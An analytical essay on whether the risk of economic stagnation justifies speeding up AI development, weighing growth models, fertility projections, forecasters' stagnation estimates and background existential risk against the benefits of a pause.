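# Does the risk of stagnation justify faster AI development? The quantities that decide the dispute

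## The dispute and the quantities it turns on

The debate over how fast to develop artificial intelligence has two camps, and both appeal to the long-term safety of civilization. Accelerationists want companies and governments to develop AI faster, or at least not to slow it down. One of their arguments concerns stagnation, a long period in which technological progress and growth in income per person nearly stop for reasons other than a global disaster. AI risk prioritizers think reducing AI catastrophe risk should come before speed. This risk is the probability that advanced AI launched at a given date causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

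In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities so that safety work can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that within weeks Thiel, the investor, was telling closed audiences in Nashville that efforts to rein in AI lead toward centralized control.

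### The two arguments

Accelerationists argue, roughly, that progress is slowing in most fields. In their view, a civilization that stops advancing does not reduce its remaining poverty and stays exposed to existing dangers because it never builds defences against them. They consider AI the most likely way to escape stagnation, so they conclude that slowing its development is also risky.

Thiel is probably the best-known holder of this view. He explained it in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, a columnist at The New York Times. New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) reproduces long passages of the interview. Thiel said that change kept accelerating from 1750 to 1970, as ships, railways, cars and planes all got faster, up to Concorde and the Apollo missions, and that most things except computing then slowed. He worries that without a way back to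 progress, society "unravels", because its institutions presuppose growth and its middle class consists of people who expect their children to do better than themselves. He thought AI was about as big as the internet in the late 1990s, which he credited with adding perhaps one percentage point to annual GDP growth for ten to fifteen years. He was unsure that this would end the stagnation, but he wanted it anyway, saying, "If all we have is A.I., I will take it." Six months later, in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he said that if society has no other source of growth, "we would be out of our minds not to take it".

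Thiel describes a slowdown, but the argument from long stagnation requires progress to almost stop. It also requires a more powerful AI than the one he described to Douthat. A technology on the scale of the internet would raise growth for a decade or so without solving the underlying problem. Transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and the pace of research at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could prevent a stagnation lasting centuries, but it is also the kind of AI that worries safety researchers most. An accelerationist who plays down the danger by calling AI an ordinary technology also gives up much of the reason to think it could prevent such a stagnation.

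The claim that a stalled civilization stays in danger comes more from economists than from Thiel. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Philip Trammell of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab argue that faster progress shortens the time a civilization spends at each dangerous stage, and that richer societies spend more on safety. In summarizing their paper, the Faster, please! newsletter post *AI acceleration* compares progress to a ladder with dangerous rungs, where a slow climber spends longer on each. Stagnation is the worst case on this view, because civilization stops partway up, when it already has nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens but still lacks better protection.

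AI risk prioritizers reply that humanity can outlast a stagnation, because the people living through it or their descendants may find a way to restart growth, whereas extinction caused by AI would be permanent. They add that safety research continues in the meantime, so an AI launched later is less likely to go wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the most severe version. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning machines smarter than any person. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute interview, *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)*, Soares argued that humanity gets no retries with such a machine. People mostly learn by trying and failing, as *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the book's online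 supplement, points out, but in Soares's view no one would survive this failure to learn from it.

One can hold the prioritizer's view without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of doom. Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% may still think that a few more years of safety work would do more good than harm.

The camps also agree on more than their slogans suggest. Thiel told Douthat that AI has risks and dangers. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and Yudkowsky recalls several years as an accelerationist. So the camps disagree mostly about how large the danger from AI is, how quickly it shrinks, and how much the world would lose by waiting.

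### Risks, discounting and whose welfare counts

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A stagnation that lasts 500 years and then ends is therefore not an existential catastrophe, however bad it is for the people who live through it. But a stagnation might never end, or humanity might die out from some other cause before it does. Prioritizers who say that humanity can wait out a stagnation are betting that neither will happen.

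The danger of dying out in the meantime depends on background risk, the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. This risk accumulates over time. At an illustrative 0.1% a year, it would come to about 1% over a decade, almost 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. A yearly risk that barely matters in a ten-year pause can therefore be the main danger in a thousand-year stagnation.

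Transition risk, by contrast, arises only once, when someone develops or deploys a new technology, no matter how long the wait. If launching AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, waiting fifty years doesn't change that figure unless people use the time to make AI safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls risk that accumulates over time "state" risk and compares the problem to a heart patient's decision about surgery. The disease could kill the patient on any day, the operation carries a one-time risk of death, and a better surgeon may become available later.

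How much a distant harm matters depends partly on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a calculation reduces the weight of future welfare. At 3% a year, welfare a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as the same welfare today, while at zero it counts in full. Discounting greatly reduces the estimated harm of a thousand-year stagnation, because most of the suffering would happen far in the future. It also reduces the estimated loss from extinction, because most of the people who would never be born would have lived far in the future, so a high rate does not automatically favor either side. A calculation that models the chance of catastrophe separately should leave it out of the discount rate to avoid counting it twice.

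The dispute also depends on whose welfare the calculation includes. The person-affecting view, in the form relevant here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. Ordinary deaths matter a great deal on this view. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, and an AI that cured ageing and disease could save many of them. The impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on the choice. On this view, a few decades of delay are a small loss compared with the loss of all future generations, so a modest reduction in the risk of extinction can justify a long wait.

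The stagnation argument fits awkwardly with the person-affecting view. Most people alive today would die before a long stagnation was well under way, so nearly all of its harm would fall on people whose interests that view does not count. An accelerationist who holds the view has strong reasons to want AI soon, such as disease, ageing and present poverty, but a stagnation lasting centuries adds little to them. The stagnation's full length matters only on the impersonal view, which is also the view on which extinction by AI is worst.

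### Now, later or never

People in this debate often conflate three choices: whether to have AI now or never, whether to have it now or some years later, and whether to develop it slightly faster or slower. The risk of stagnation affects each choice differently.

The accelerationist argument would be strongest if humanity had to make a permanent choice between launching AI now and renouncing it. Renouncing it would mean accepting the full probability that a civilization without AI stagnates, with no hope that AI might later restart growth. Background risk would also keep accumulating. At the illustrative 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 5,000 years exceeds 99%. If AI would lower that yearly risk, even a large one-time risk from launching it might be worth taking.

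Leading opponents of faster AI development do not propose giving up AI permanently, so showing that AI now is better than AI never would not refute their proposals. Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy and says the real alternative is taking the time to do the job properly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances only until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while people keep access to current, safe applications.

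When the choice is between AI now and AI some years later, AI arrives either way, so the chance that a civilization permanently without AI would stagnate has little bearing on the choice. Ten years of slower growth would be a real loss, but not a long stagnation. The case for speed based on stagnation therefore depends on whether the delay itself makes a long stagnation more likely.

A ban on AI development might lead to wider stagnation, because it could outlast the reason for it or the institutions that enforce it could start restricting other research. In his Nashville lectures, Thiel casts AI regulation as a step toward a "one world government" that halts technological progress, and so as something that would not stay temporary. This is an empirical claim about institutions, and a badly drafted treaty could prove it right. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would end the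 halt once AI development is safe enough, but somebody has to judge when that is, and a cautious judge could wait a very long time. Yudkowsky, however, argues that medical research can continue without superintelligence and that narrowly focused AI can speed it up. If so, a halt to superintelligence need not stop other progress.

Most actual decisions are smaller, such as a company postponing a release or a government adding a month of testing, and they move the date of transformative AI by weeks. A change of that size hardly affects the chance of a long stagnation and allows only a few weeks of extra safety work, so the decision depends on comparing two small quantities. The total risks of stagnation and AI catastrophe are a poor guide to that comparison. A person convinced that a world without AI would stagnate can still favour a slightly slower pace, because AI would still arrive. A person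 who puts AI catastrophe risk at 50% has no reason to support a delay in which nobody does any safety work.

The ladder argument also looks weaker at the margin. If safe AI takes ten steps, as in the example in Faster, please!, a civilization might take them in five years or in twenty. If the risk is 1% a year, the total is about 5% over five years and about 18% over twenty. But if each step carries a 1% risk however long it takes, the total is just under 10% at either pace, and the slower pace can be safer if people use the extra time to reduce the risk of each step. Whether speed reduces risk therefore depends on how much of the danger is background risk and how much is transition risk.

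### What a delay gains and costs

*p* is the risk of AI catastrophe at a given launch date. The rate of safety progress, *r*, is the proportion by which *p* falls for each year of delay. If *p* is 20% and *r* is 5% a year, the first year of delay lowers *p* by one percentage point, to 19%. *h* is the background risk per year.

The last symbol, *s*, is the added stagnation probability, meaning how much a given slowdown of AI raises the chance of a long stagnation. If that chance is 10% without the slowdown and 12% with it, *s* is two percentage points, and only those two points count against the slowdown. The value depends on the policy, so a three-month pause in one company would have a very different *s* from a worldwide treaty with no end date.

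Delaying AI reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by as much as safety work achieves in the extra time. Delay also exposes humanity to background risk while it waits, and it adds an expected harm from long stagnation, which is the increase in the probability of stagnation multiplied by the harm it would do. The deaths and lost income during the waiting years are further harms, which matter a great deal on the person-affecting view but little on the impersonal one. Faster development reduces all these harms but gives up the safety gains that delay would bring.

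The harms of stagnation and existential catastrophe can only be added together if they are measured on the same scale. An *s* of two percentage points would count as much as 0.4 points of extinction risk if a long stagnation were a fifth as bad as extinction, but only as much as 0.02 points if it were a hundredth as bad. In the second case, even a little safety progress would outweigh the risk of stagnation.

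## How likely stagnation is without advanced AI

How large *s* can be depends first on how likely a civilization is to stagnate without advanced AI. Growth economists have a reason to think it might. New ideas raise income per person, but each gain takes more research than the last, and the number of people who could do that research will probably start to fall this century.

### Why growth might stop

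*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the amount of growth each researcher produces. Across industries, products and firms, it finds that the number of researchers rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Its main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by about 94%, and the industry has had to double its research workforce roughly every eleven years.

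No economy can go on doubling its researchers like that forever. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens if the population shrinks instead. In simplified form, his equation is

*g* = α × *N* ÷ *A*ᵝ

where *g* is the growth rate of technology, *N* is the population, *A* is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. Jones lets everyone contribute ideas, so he does not separate researchers from other workers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a constant population would produce constant growth forever. The case studies by Bloom and colleagues suggest a β of about 3, which means that each doubling of technology cuts the growth a given population can produce to an eighth. Sustaining growth of 1% a year then takes a research workforce that grows by 3% a year.

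William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, made the same argument in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In a video summarizing his chapter on stagnation, A Happier World uses a more cautious estimate, in which each doubling of technology needs four times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 10 years, a research workforce of constant size needs 40 years for the next, then 160, then 640.

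A shrinking population makes this worse because it puts a ceiling on income per person. Jones's worked example starts with technology growing at 1% a year and a population falling at 1% a year. The ceiling, as a multiple of present income, is the βth root of 1 + β × *g* ÷ η, where *g* is the starting growth rate and η is the rate of population decline. With β at 3, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. A second set of estimates, which allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, gives about 1.9. Income per person would therefore level off 60 to 90% above today's level while the population kept shrinking. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, the shrinking population alone would stop growth at about 2.7 times present income.

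Jones writes that technology would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to the ceiling. His formula gives those figures for a population falling by 0.5% a year. If the population falls by 1% a year, technology gets halfway in about 50 to 75 years.

Comparing the shrinking population with a constant one shows how much of the slowdown comes from each cause. The figures below come from Jones's equation with β = 3.

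| Years from now | Growth, constant population | Growth, population falling 1% a year | Income, constant population (today = 1) | Income, falling population (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.40% | 0.28% | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.13% | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 0.14% | 0.04% | 1.91 | 1.53 |

Most of the slowdown in the first century happens even with a constant population, because ideas get harder to find. Population decline matters more later. Income keeps rising without limit if the population is constant, though ever more slowly, but levels off if the population shrinks. At 0.13% annual growth, income would take more than five centuries to double, which is slow enough to count as stagnation.

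The equation leaves out an important way to delay stagnation, which is to increase the small share of people who do research. If the population fell by 1% a year, that share would have to rise by about 4% a year to keep growth at 1%. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the share would last for 58 years. According to IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, a 2026 paper by Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz makes the related argument that countries that invest strongly in education and productivity can thrive with fewer births. That is plausible for several decades. The ceiling remains, because the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%, but raising that share could easily delay the onset of stagnation from this century to the next.

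### Population and growth so far

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, still its flagship projection, puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade ago. In its central projection, the population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. Women had 2.3 children on average in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990, and more than half of all countries were below 2.1, the level at which a population holds steady in the long run.

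The decline may come sooner than the UN projects. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think humanity probably fell below replacement fertility in 2026, for the first time. They studied 236 countries and found that fertility is now falling because of trends specific to each country, 219 of them downward and none leveling off. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the two economists expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier than the UN projects. In recent data from 37 countries, births were 9.3% below the UN's projections. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) expects low fertility to persist and notes that the UN has had to revise its projections down substantially.

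Even on these figures, the world is still some way from Jones's 1% annual decline. With thirty years between generations, that decline implies roughly 1.55 births per woman worldwide. Many rich countries are already near or below that level, and spending has not reversed the fall in births in at least one of them. Aris reports that Singapore committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 budget, after its fertility rate fell to 0.87. Jones also shows that a society which waits too long to adopt good fertility policies can get stuck in decline even if it then does everything right. But he concedes that groups with very high fertility, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, might eventually grow large enough as a share of the population to reverse the trend.

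Growth shows no sign yet of approaching zero. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, plots average US income per person from the late nineteenth century to the 2020s, and it stays close to a line rising 2% a year. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet didn't raise growth above that rate for long, but Jones suggests that they may have kept it from slowing. If so, the steady 2% is less reassuring than it looks, because it depended on a series of great inventions and a growing research workforce.

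If world population peaks between 2056 and the 2080s, the long flat part of Jones's curve falls mostly after 2100. A marked slowdown before then is quite possible, but population decline alone is unlikely to bring growth close to a halt by 2100.

### MacAskill's 35% and Lifland's 5%

Few people have put a number on the chance of stagnation. In an endnote to his book, MacAskill put the chance of stagnation this century at 35% and called it the most likely of four broad paths for the world. The forecaster Eli Lifland called this far too high in a review, *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), and gave his own estimate of 5%. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave estimates ranging from 1 to 10%, which also combined to 5%. Lifland was one of the five, so the group's figure is only partly independent of his.

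The two men disagreed even more about AI. Lifland put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%, barring an earlier catastrophe. He inferred a figure of about 33% for MacAskill from an endnote, by adding MacAskill's 30% for faster-than-exponential growth to his 3% for a takeover by AI. If transformative AI rules out stagnation, then stagnation can happen only if such AI does not arrive. Dividing each man's probability of stagnation by his probability that transformative AI does not arrive therefore gives his estimate of the chance of stagnation without it.

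| | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2100 | about 33% | about 80% |
| No transformative AI by 2100 | about 67% | about 20% |
| Stagnation if it does not arrive | about 52% | about 25% |
| Stagnation this century, overall | 35% | 5% |

MacAskill's and Lifland's overall estimates of the chance of stagnation differ sevenfold, but their estimates for a world without advanced AI differ only twofold. If MacAskill had kept his 52% estimate for that world but accepted Lifland's view of AI, his overall estimate would have dropped from 35% to about 10%.

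An accelerationist asking what happens if humanity forgoes AI should therefore start from roughly 25 to 52%, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the worry by citing 5%. But two features of the forecast make these numbers weaker evidence for the worry. Lifland notes that it defines stagnation as a slowdown in GDP growth apart from global catastrophes, which is a much weaker condition than growth in income per person nearly stopping for centuries. Growth in total GDP also slows when the population shrinks, even if each person keeps getting richer.

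The other problem is that a world where AI fails to arrive differs from a world where governments prevent it. If nobody manages to build transformative AI by 2100, a likely reason is that science and technology have slowed generally. Stagnation would then be more common in such worlds even if the lack of AI didn't cause it. Stagnation might be less likely under a ban in an otherwise inventive world.

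### Lifland's reasons for a lower figure

Lifland had several reasons besides AI timelines to think MacAskill too gloomy. One was that other technologies, mainly human cloning and genetic enhancement, could restart growth. He thought both were already feasible or close to it, and held back mostly by taboos. He argued that if stagnation began to look likely, some country would try them, since the first to succeed might become a world power.

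Suppose that enhancement doubled everyone's research output at once, in the example with a population falling 1% a year. By a rough calculation with Jones's equation, the ceiling on income would rise from about 1.6 to 1.9 times today's level, so growth would still stop. Sustaining 1% growth permanently would require research output per person to more than triple every thirty-year generation. Cloning could help more, because it could stop the population from falling, but growth would still slow with a constant population. A country would also have to notice the stagnation, overcome the taboo and then wait more than twenty years for the children to grow up. These technologies therefore seem better suited to shortening a stagnation than to preventing one.

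Lifland also doubted the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. MacAskill argued that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth has stayed level or declined a little, so research productivity must have fallen at least 500-fold. Lifland accepted the growth in effort but thought it plausible that the true pace of progress had risen by a factor of 5 to 50 and that official statistics had missed most of the increase. His reasons were that many of the most talented people now work in software, GDP barely counts what users gain from free services such as search engines, and discoveries can take decades to affect the economy.

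This objection has some force, but it would not eliminate the decline. Even if progress had sped up by a factor of 5 to 50, research productivity would still have fallen 10- to 100-fold. The upper end of that speedup is also very hard to believe as a claim about living standards. Even a fivefold understatement would turn 2% growth into 10%, and incomes would be doubling about every seven years. MacAskill had already argued in an endnote to his book that GDP probably understated progress before 1970 by even more than it does now, in which case the correction would go the other way. Lifland didn't find that convincing. The evidence on chips doesn't depend on this dispute, since one can measure chip density and count researchers without using GDP.

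His better point is that a discovery doesn't show up in productivity statistics until it reaches the economy. In 2022 he gave AI research as an example. He also argued that progress slows within a scientific approach and then speeds up when a new approach opens new problems, as happened in deep learning after GPT-3. This describes individual fields well, but the long US growth record already includes such breakthroughs, and they were enough to keep growth at 2% only while the number of researchers was rising.

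These reasons don't settle whether 25% or 52% is closer to the truth. They give some grounds for an estimate below MacAskill's over the next few decades, but the fertility data since 2022 are grounds for a higher one over the next few centuries.

### How AI progress changes the estimates

Most of the gap in the 2022 forecasts came from AI timelines, which have since changed a good deal. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-related tasks. The length was around an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks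 with checkable answers.

Forecasts that cover more of the economy than software tasks predict slower progress. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) answered 2047. Both answers assume that AI reaches this milestone this century, so they do not measure how likely that is.

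Neither source gives a new probability of transformative AI by 2100, but MacAskill's implied 33% now looks much too low. If the probability is 90%, and the chance of stagnation without AI is still 25 to 52%, the overall chance of stagnation this century would be about 2.5 to 5%. If the probability of transformative AI is 95%, the overall chance would be between 1 and 3%.

Those totals use the 2022 figures for a world without advanced AI, which may be out of date. When advanced AI seemed technically remote, most of the chance of not getting it came from the possibility that researchers would try and fail. As technical failure becomes less likely, a larger share of that chance comes from war, catastrophe or a deliberate ban. A ban that lasted until 2100 might also hold back other research. The overall chance of stagnation has fallen, but a larger share of it now depends on policy.

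The rest comes from the possibility that very capable AI arrives and growth does not respond. In his 2025 lecture, Jones extended his equation to cover research partly done by machines. In the long run, technology grows at a rate equal to the sum of the research workforce's growth rate and the boost from continuing automation, divided by β. If β is 3 and the number of scientists falls by 1% a year, automation has to add more than 1% a year to effective research for growth to continue, and 4% a year for growth of 1%. That is not a demanding pace for AI. If machines took over all research tasks, growth could explode in the same model.

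In the lecture's pessimistic case, AI is the latest in a series of great inventions and keeps growth at 2% for a while longer. Tasks that people still have to do would become bottlenecks, as they did in earlier waves of automation. The effects might also take decades to appear, since electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. This case only partly supports the accelerationist. AI would delay stagnation, so its absence would matter, but it would not solve the underlying problem, and getting it a few years sooner would change little about the following centuries.

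MacAskill, who put the risk of stagnation at 35%, wrote that speeding up AI could reduce that risk, but that he didn't know whether doing so would be good or bad overall.

### How a slowdown could become a long stagnation

These probabilities are different from *s*, the amount that a particular slowdown adds to the chance of a long stagnation. *s* is approximately the chance that the slowdown becomes permanent multiplied by the chance that a civilization permanently without AI stagnates, because both have to happen for the slowdown to cause a long stagnation.

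Suppose a pause has a 1% chance of becoming permanent. With the 25 to 52% chance of stagnation from the 2022 forecasts, *s* is 0.25 to 0.52 percentage points. Those forecasts stop at 2100, but a permanent ban would last longer. Under Jones's equation, stagnation is the expected outcome over several centuries unless fertility recovers or some other technology takes the place of AI, so the chance of stagnation under a permanent ban could approach 100%. Even then, *s* could exceed 1% only if a temporary pause also damaged research outside AI. The chance that a pause becomes permanent therefore matters most to *s*, and it is also the least understood factor.

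Bostrom describes several ways in which a pause might never end:

- Leaders may keep postponing. When the launch date arrives they prefer to wait a little longer, and they reason the same way at the next date.
- Each generation of decision-makers may be young and healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades, even if everyone wants AI eventually.
- A political movement against AI may attach such a stigma to superintelligence that no government dares to lift the ban.
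- Regulators may allow AI only once it meets a safety standard that nobody can specify precisely enough to satisfy.
- A tightly enforced global agreement may leave no country where development could continue, and the system that enforces it may become totalitarian.

The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends heavily on the kind of pause. Bostrom sees little risk if the leading company delays a launch to take extra precautions, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium can last longer, and he thinks it is more likely to outlive its purpose if it results from a broad anti-AI campaign than if officials adopt it on technical grounds. He considers the risk greatest for an effectively enforced international ban. He also thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay wherever several actors remain free to build AI.

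The enforcement that makes a pause work also makes it harder to end, which is an awkward trade-off for advocates of a treaty. But a long stagnation can result only if enforcement keeps working for centuries. Bostrom himself raises the possibility that hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause until dangerous models run on consumer computers, which no treaty could then control. The pause would then end badly, but not in a stagnation caused by the absence of AI.

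There is hardly any evidence for estimating the chance of permanence, and Bostrom gives no probability for it. Human cloning shows that a taboo can hold back a feasible technology for a long time, but cloning never had anything like AI's potential for profit or military power. Lifland's argument about taboos applies here too. If a stagnating country would break the taboo on cloning to restore growth, it would have at least as much reason to break a ban on AI, which makes permanence less likely. If the world could instead enforce a ban on AI through centuries of stagnation, it could probably also enforce one on genetic enhancement, and Lifland's alternative way out of stagnation would not be available.

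If a worldwide treaty has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming permanent, *s* is at most 0.1 percentage points, and if the chance is one in ten, *s* is at most 10 points. Existing data don't rule out either estimate.

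## How long stagnation would last and how much danger it would add

The added stagnation probability, *s*, measures how much more likely a long stagnation becomes if AI development slows down, but not how bad that stagnation would be. People living through it would be poorer than they could have been. On the impersonal view, a greater harm is that humanity might die out before growth restarted. The chance of that depends on how many years the stagnation would last and how dangerous each year would be.

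### What could make a stagnation last

A stagnation ends once a single country restarts technological progress and keeps it going. In passages that Lifland quotes, MacAskill thinks some country would probably do this, as long as the world had a variety of societies whose cultures and institutions kept changing. But he also describes ways a stagnation could last centuries or even millennia.

Most of the world already shares a global culture to a significant extent, so if that culture turned against science, there might be no dissenting society left to restart growth, especially under a world government. Stagnation might also preserve the culture that produced it. According to Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), an article on MacAskill's book, civilization's structures can be changed during rapid growth but are likely to become rigid before long, which would lock in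 whatever values are dominant then.

Lifland gives less than a 5% chance that the world's culture becomes uniform and then stays uniform for millennia. He thinks the world is still fairly diverse, that cultures tend to become more alike as transformative technologies spread, and that a stagnant world would have weaker tools for enforcing conformity. The point about tools is less convincing if a ban on AI caused the stagnation, because the ban's enforcers would still have today's surveillance technology.

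Population decline could also prolong a stagnation, since a country with few people has to be much more inventive to restart growth on its own. Lifland replies that a few high-fertility cultures would eventually dominate a diverse world, so the decline would persist only if the world were culturally uniform. MacAskill answers that modern secular culture has already begun to absorb some high-fertility religious groups. *Population Flows and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2023) argues that low fertility may last for centuries, because people with more opportunities have fewer children.

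But a stagnation cannot last indefinitely if the population keeps shrinking. If a population of 10 billion shrank by 1% a year, about 1.3 billion people would remain after two centuries, fewer than half a million after a thousand years, and nobody after about 2,300 years. For a stagnation to last ten thousand years, fertility would therefore have to recover enough to stop the decline, but not enough to restart growth. That is possible under Jones's equation, in which a constant population as large as today's would become only about 6.7 times richer in ten thousand years. Still, population decline explains a stagnation of a few centuries much better than one of ten thousand years.

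Lifland thinks repeated catastrophes are the most plausible cause of a very long stagnation, because each could interrupt a recovery. He thinks the best remedy in that case would be to prevent the catastrophes or prepare for rebuilding, for example with refuges, rather than to speed up research in general. The accelerationist argument also fits such a future poorly, because disasters rather than a lack of AI would be holding technology back.

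A small chance of a very long stagnation can greatly raise the expected length. In MacAskill's example, a stagnation with a 90% chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years has an expected length of over a thousand years. Lifland puts the expected length at 600 years and gives less than a 2% chance to ten thousand years or more, but he is only 70% confident that the right figure is below a thousand. These are judgments, and no modern civilization has been through a long stagnation that could test them.

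### From length to danger

If the background risk *h* stays constant, the chance that a catastrophe happens during a stagnation of *L* years is

1 − exp(−*hL*)

where exp(−*hL*) is the chance of surviving the whole period. When *hL* is small, the danger is roughly *h* times *L*, so a stagnation twice as long is about twice as dangerous. When *hL* is large, extra years add little, because humanity has probably died out already.

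The following calculation applies the formula to MacAskill's and Lifland's estimates, which neither of them does. MacAskill's illustration gives stagnation a 90% chance of lasting "a couple of centuries", taken here as 200 years, and a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 years, so the mean is 1,180 years. At the illustrative background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 26%, with about 16 percentage points from the short case and 10 from the long case. If stagnation were certain to last 1,180 years, the chance would be 69%.

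The mean overstates the danger because it counts every year equally. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 90% after 2,300 years. The remaining 7,700 years of the long case account for 770 of the 1,180 years in the mean, but add only one percentage point to the overall chance of catastrophe.

Lifland's estimate can be compared in the same way if we assume a simple distribution. A 2% chance of stagnation lasting 10,000 years and a 98% chance of it lasting 408 years would match his mean of 600 years.

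| Yearly background risk | 1,180 years for certain | MacAskill's illustration | Distribution with Lifland's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.008% | 9.0% | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.04% | 38% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 69% | 26% | 35% |

At low yearly risks, MacAskill's illustration is the more dangerous of the two because its mean length is longer. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, it is the less dangerous, because it puts most of the probability on stagnation lasting just 200 years. Lifland multiplied a sevenfold gap in probability by a 1.5-fold gap in expected length to argue that MacAskill overestimated the extinction risk from stagnation about tenfold. Multiplying by expected length is reasonable if the yearly risk, *h*, is low but can mislead if *h* is high.

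Uncertainty about *h* has a similar effect. If *h* is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero, its mean is 0.1%, but the danger over 1,180 years is 45%, compared with 69% if *h* were known to be 0.1%.

### How large the yearly risk might be

Natural risks are the best understood part of background risk, and they are tiny. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that humanity's natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year, or at most about 1% over ten thousand years. The estimate is based on the record of large natural catastrophes and how long mammal species typically survive. So if a long stagnation is dangerous, nearly all of the danger must come from people.

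Trammell and Aschenbrenner set human-made risk at about 0.1% a year today, to match a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Stern's figure is often cited, but it is an assumption rather than a measurement. He included it in his discount rate to allow for the possibility that future generations will not exist.

The forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early draft of the research that led to the joint paper, includes lower figures. One participant started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which give about a 19% chance of existential catastrophe from human causes over the next century. Most of that risk comes from AI and from technologies that do not exist yet. The participant removed unaligned AI and unforeseen risks, reduced the risk from engineered pandemics by an uncertain amount, and arrived at 0.3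 to 4% a century, or roughly 0.003 to 0.04% a year.

History does little to narrow the range. Humanity has survived about eighty years with nuclear weapons, but the chance of surviving that long would have been 92% at a risk of 0.1% a year and 45% even at 1%. The record is evidence against very high annual risks, but we cannot use it to distinguish 0.1% from 0.003%. In MacAskill's illustration, the danger is 26% at the higher value and 3% at the lower.

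Stopping progress might also change *h*. The participant who used Ord's figures expected it to fall, since nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. Another participant replied that Ord's figure for the century mostly reflects technologies still to come, whereas today's risk comes mainly from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. As an illustration, if today's risk were 1% a century, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8%. The distinction is sound, because ending research would prevent dangers from new inventions without removing existing ones.

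The risk could fall much further if people kept working on safety while the rest of the economy stood still. During stagnation, they could sign treaties, dismantle weapons, improve relations between rival powers or develop clean energy. But a society with no growth would have to give up something else for each new safety measure, and if its institutions depend on growth, as Thiel believes, it might also be more prone to conflict.

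The risk could also rise during stagnation. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, argues that society keeps changing even when technology doesn't, because people keep finding new uses for what they already have. Its example is the movement against nuclear power, which left countries burning more coal because demand for electricity kept growing. Knowledge of how to engineer a pathogen could likewise spread for decades after the last discovery. And if the population kept shrinking, it might become small enough for a lesser disaster to cause human extinction, a worry that Kuruc attributes to the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears.

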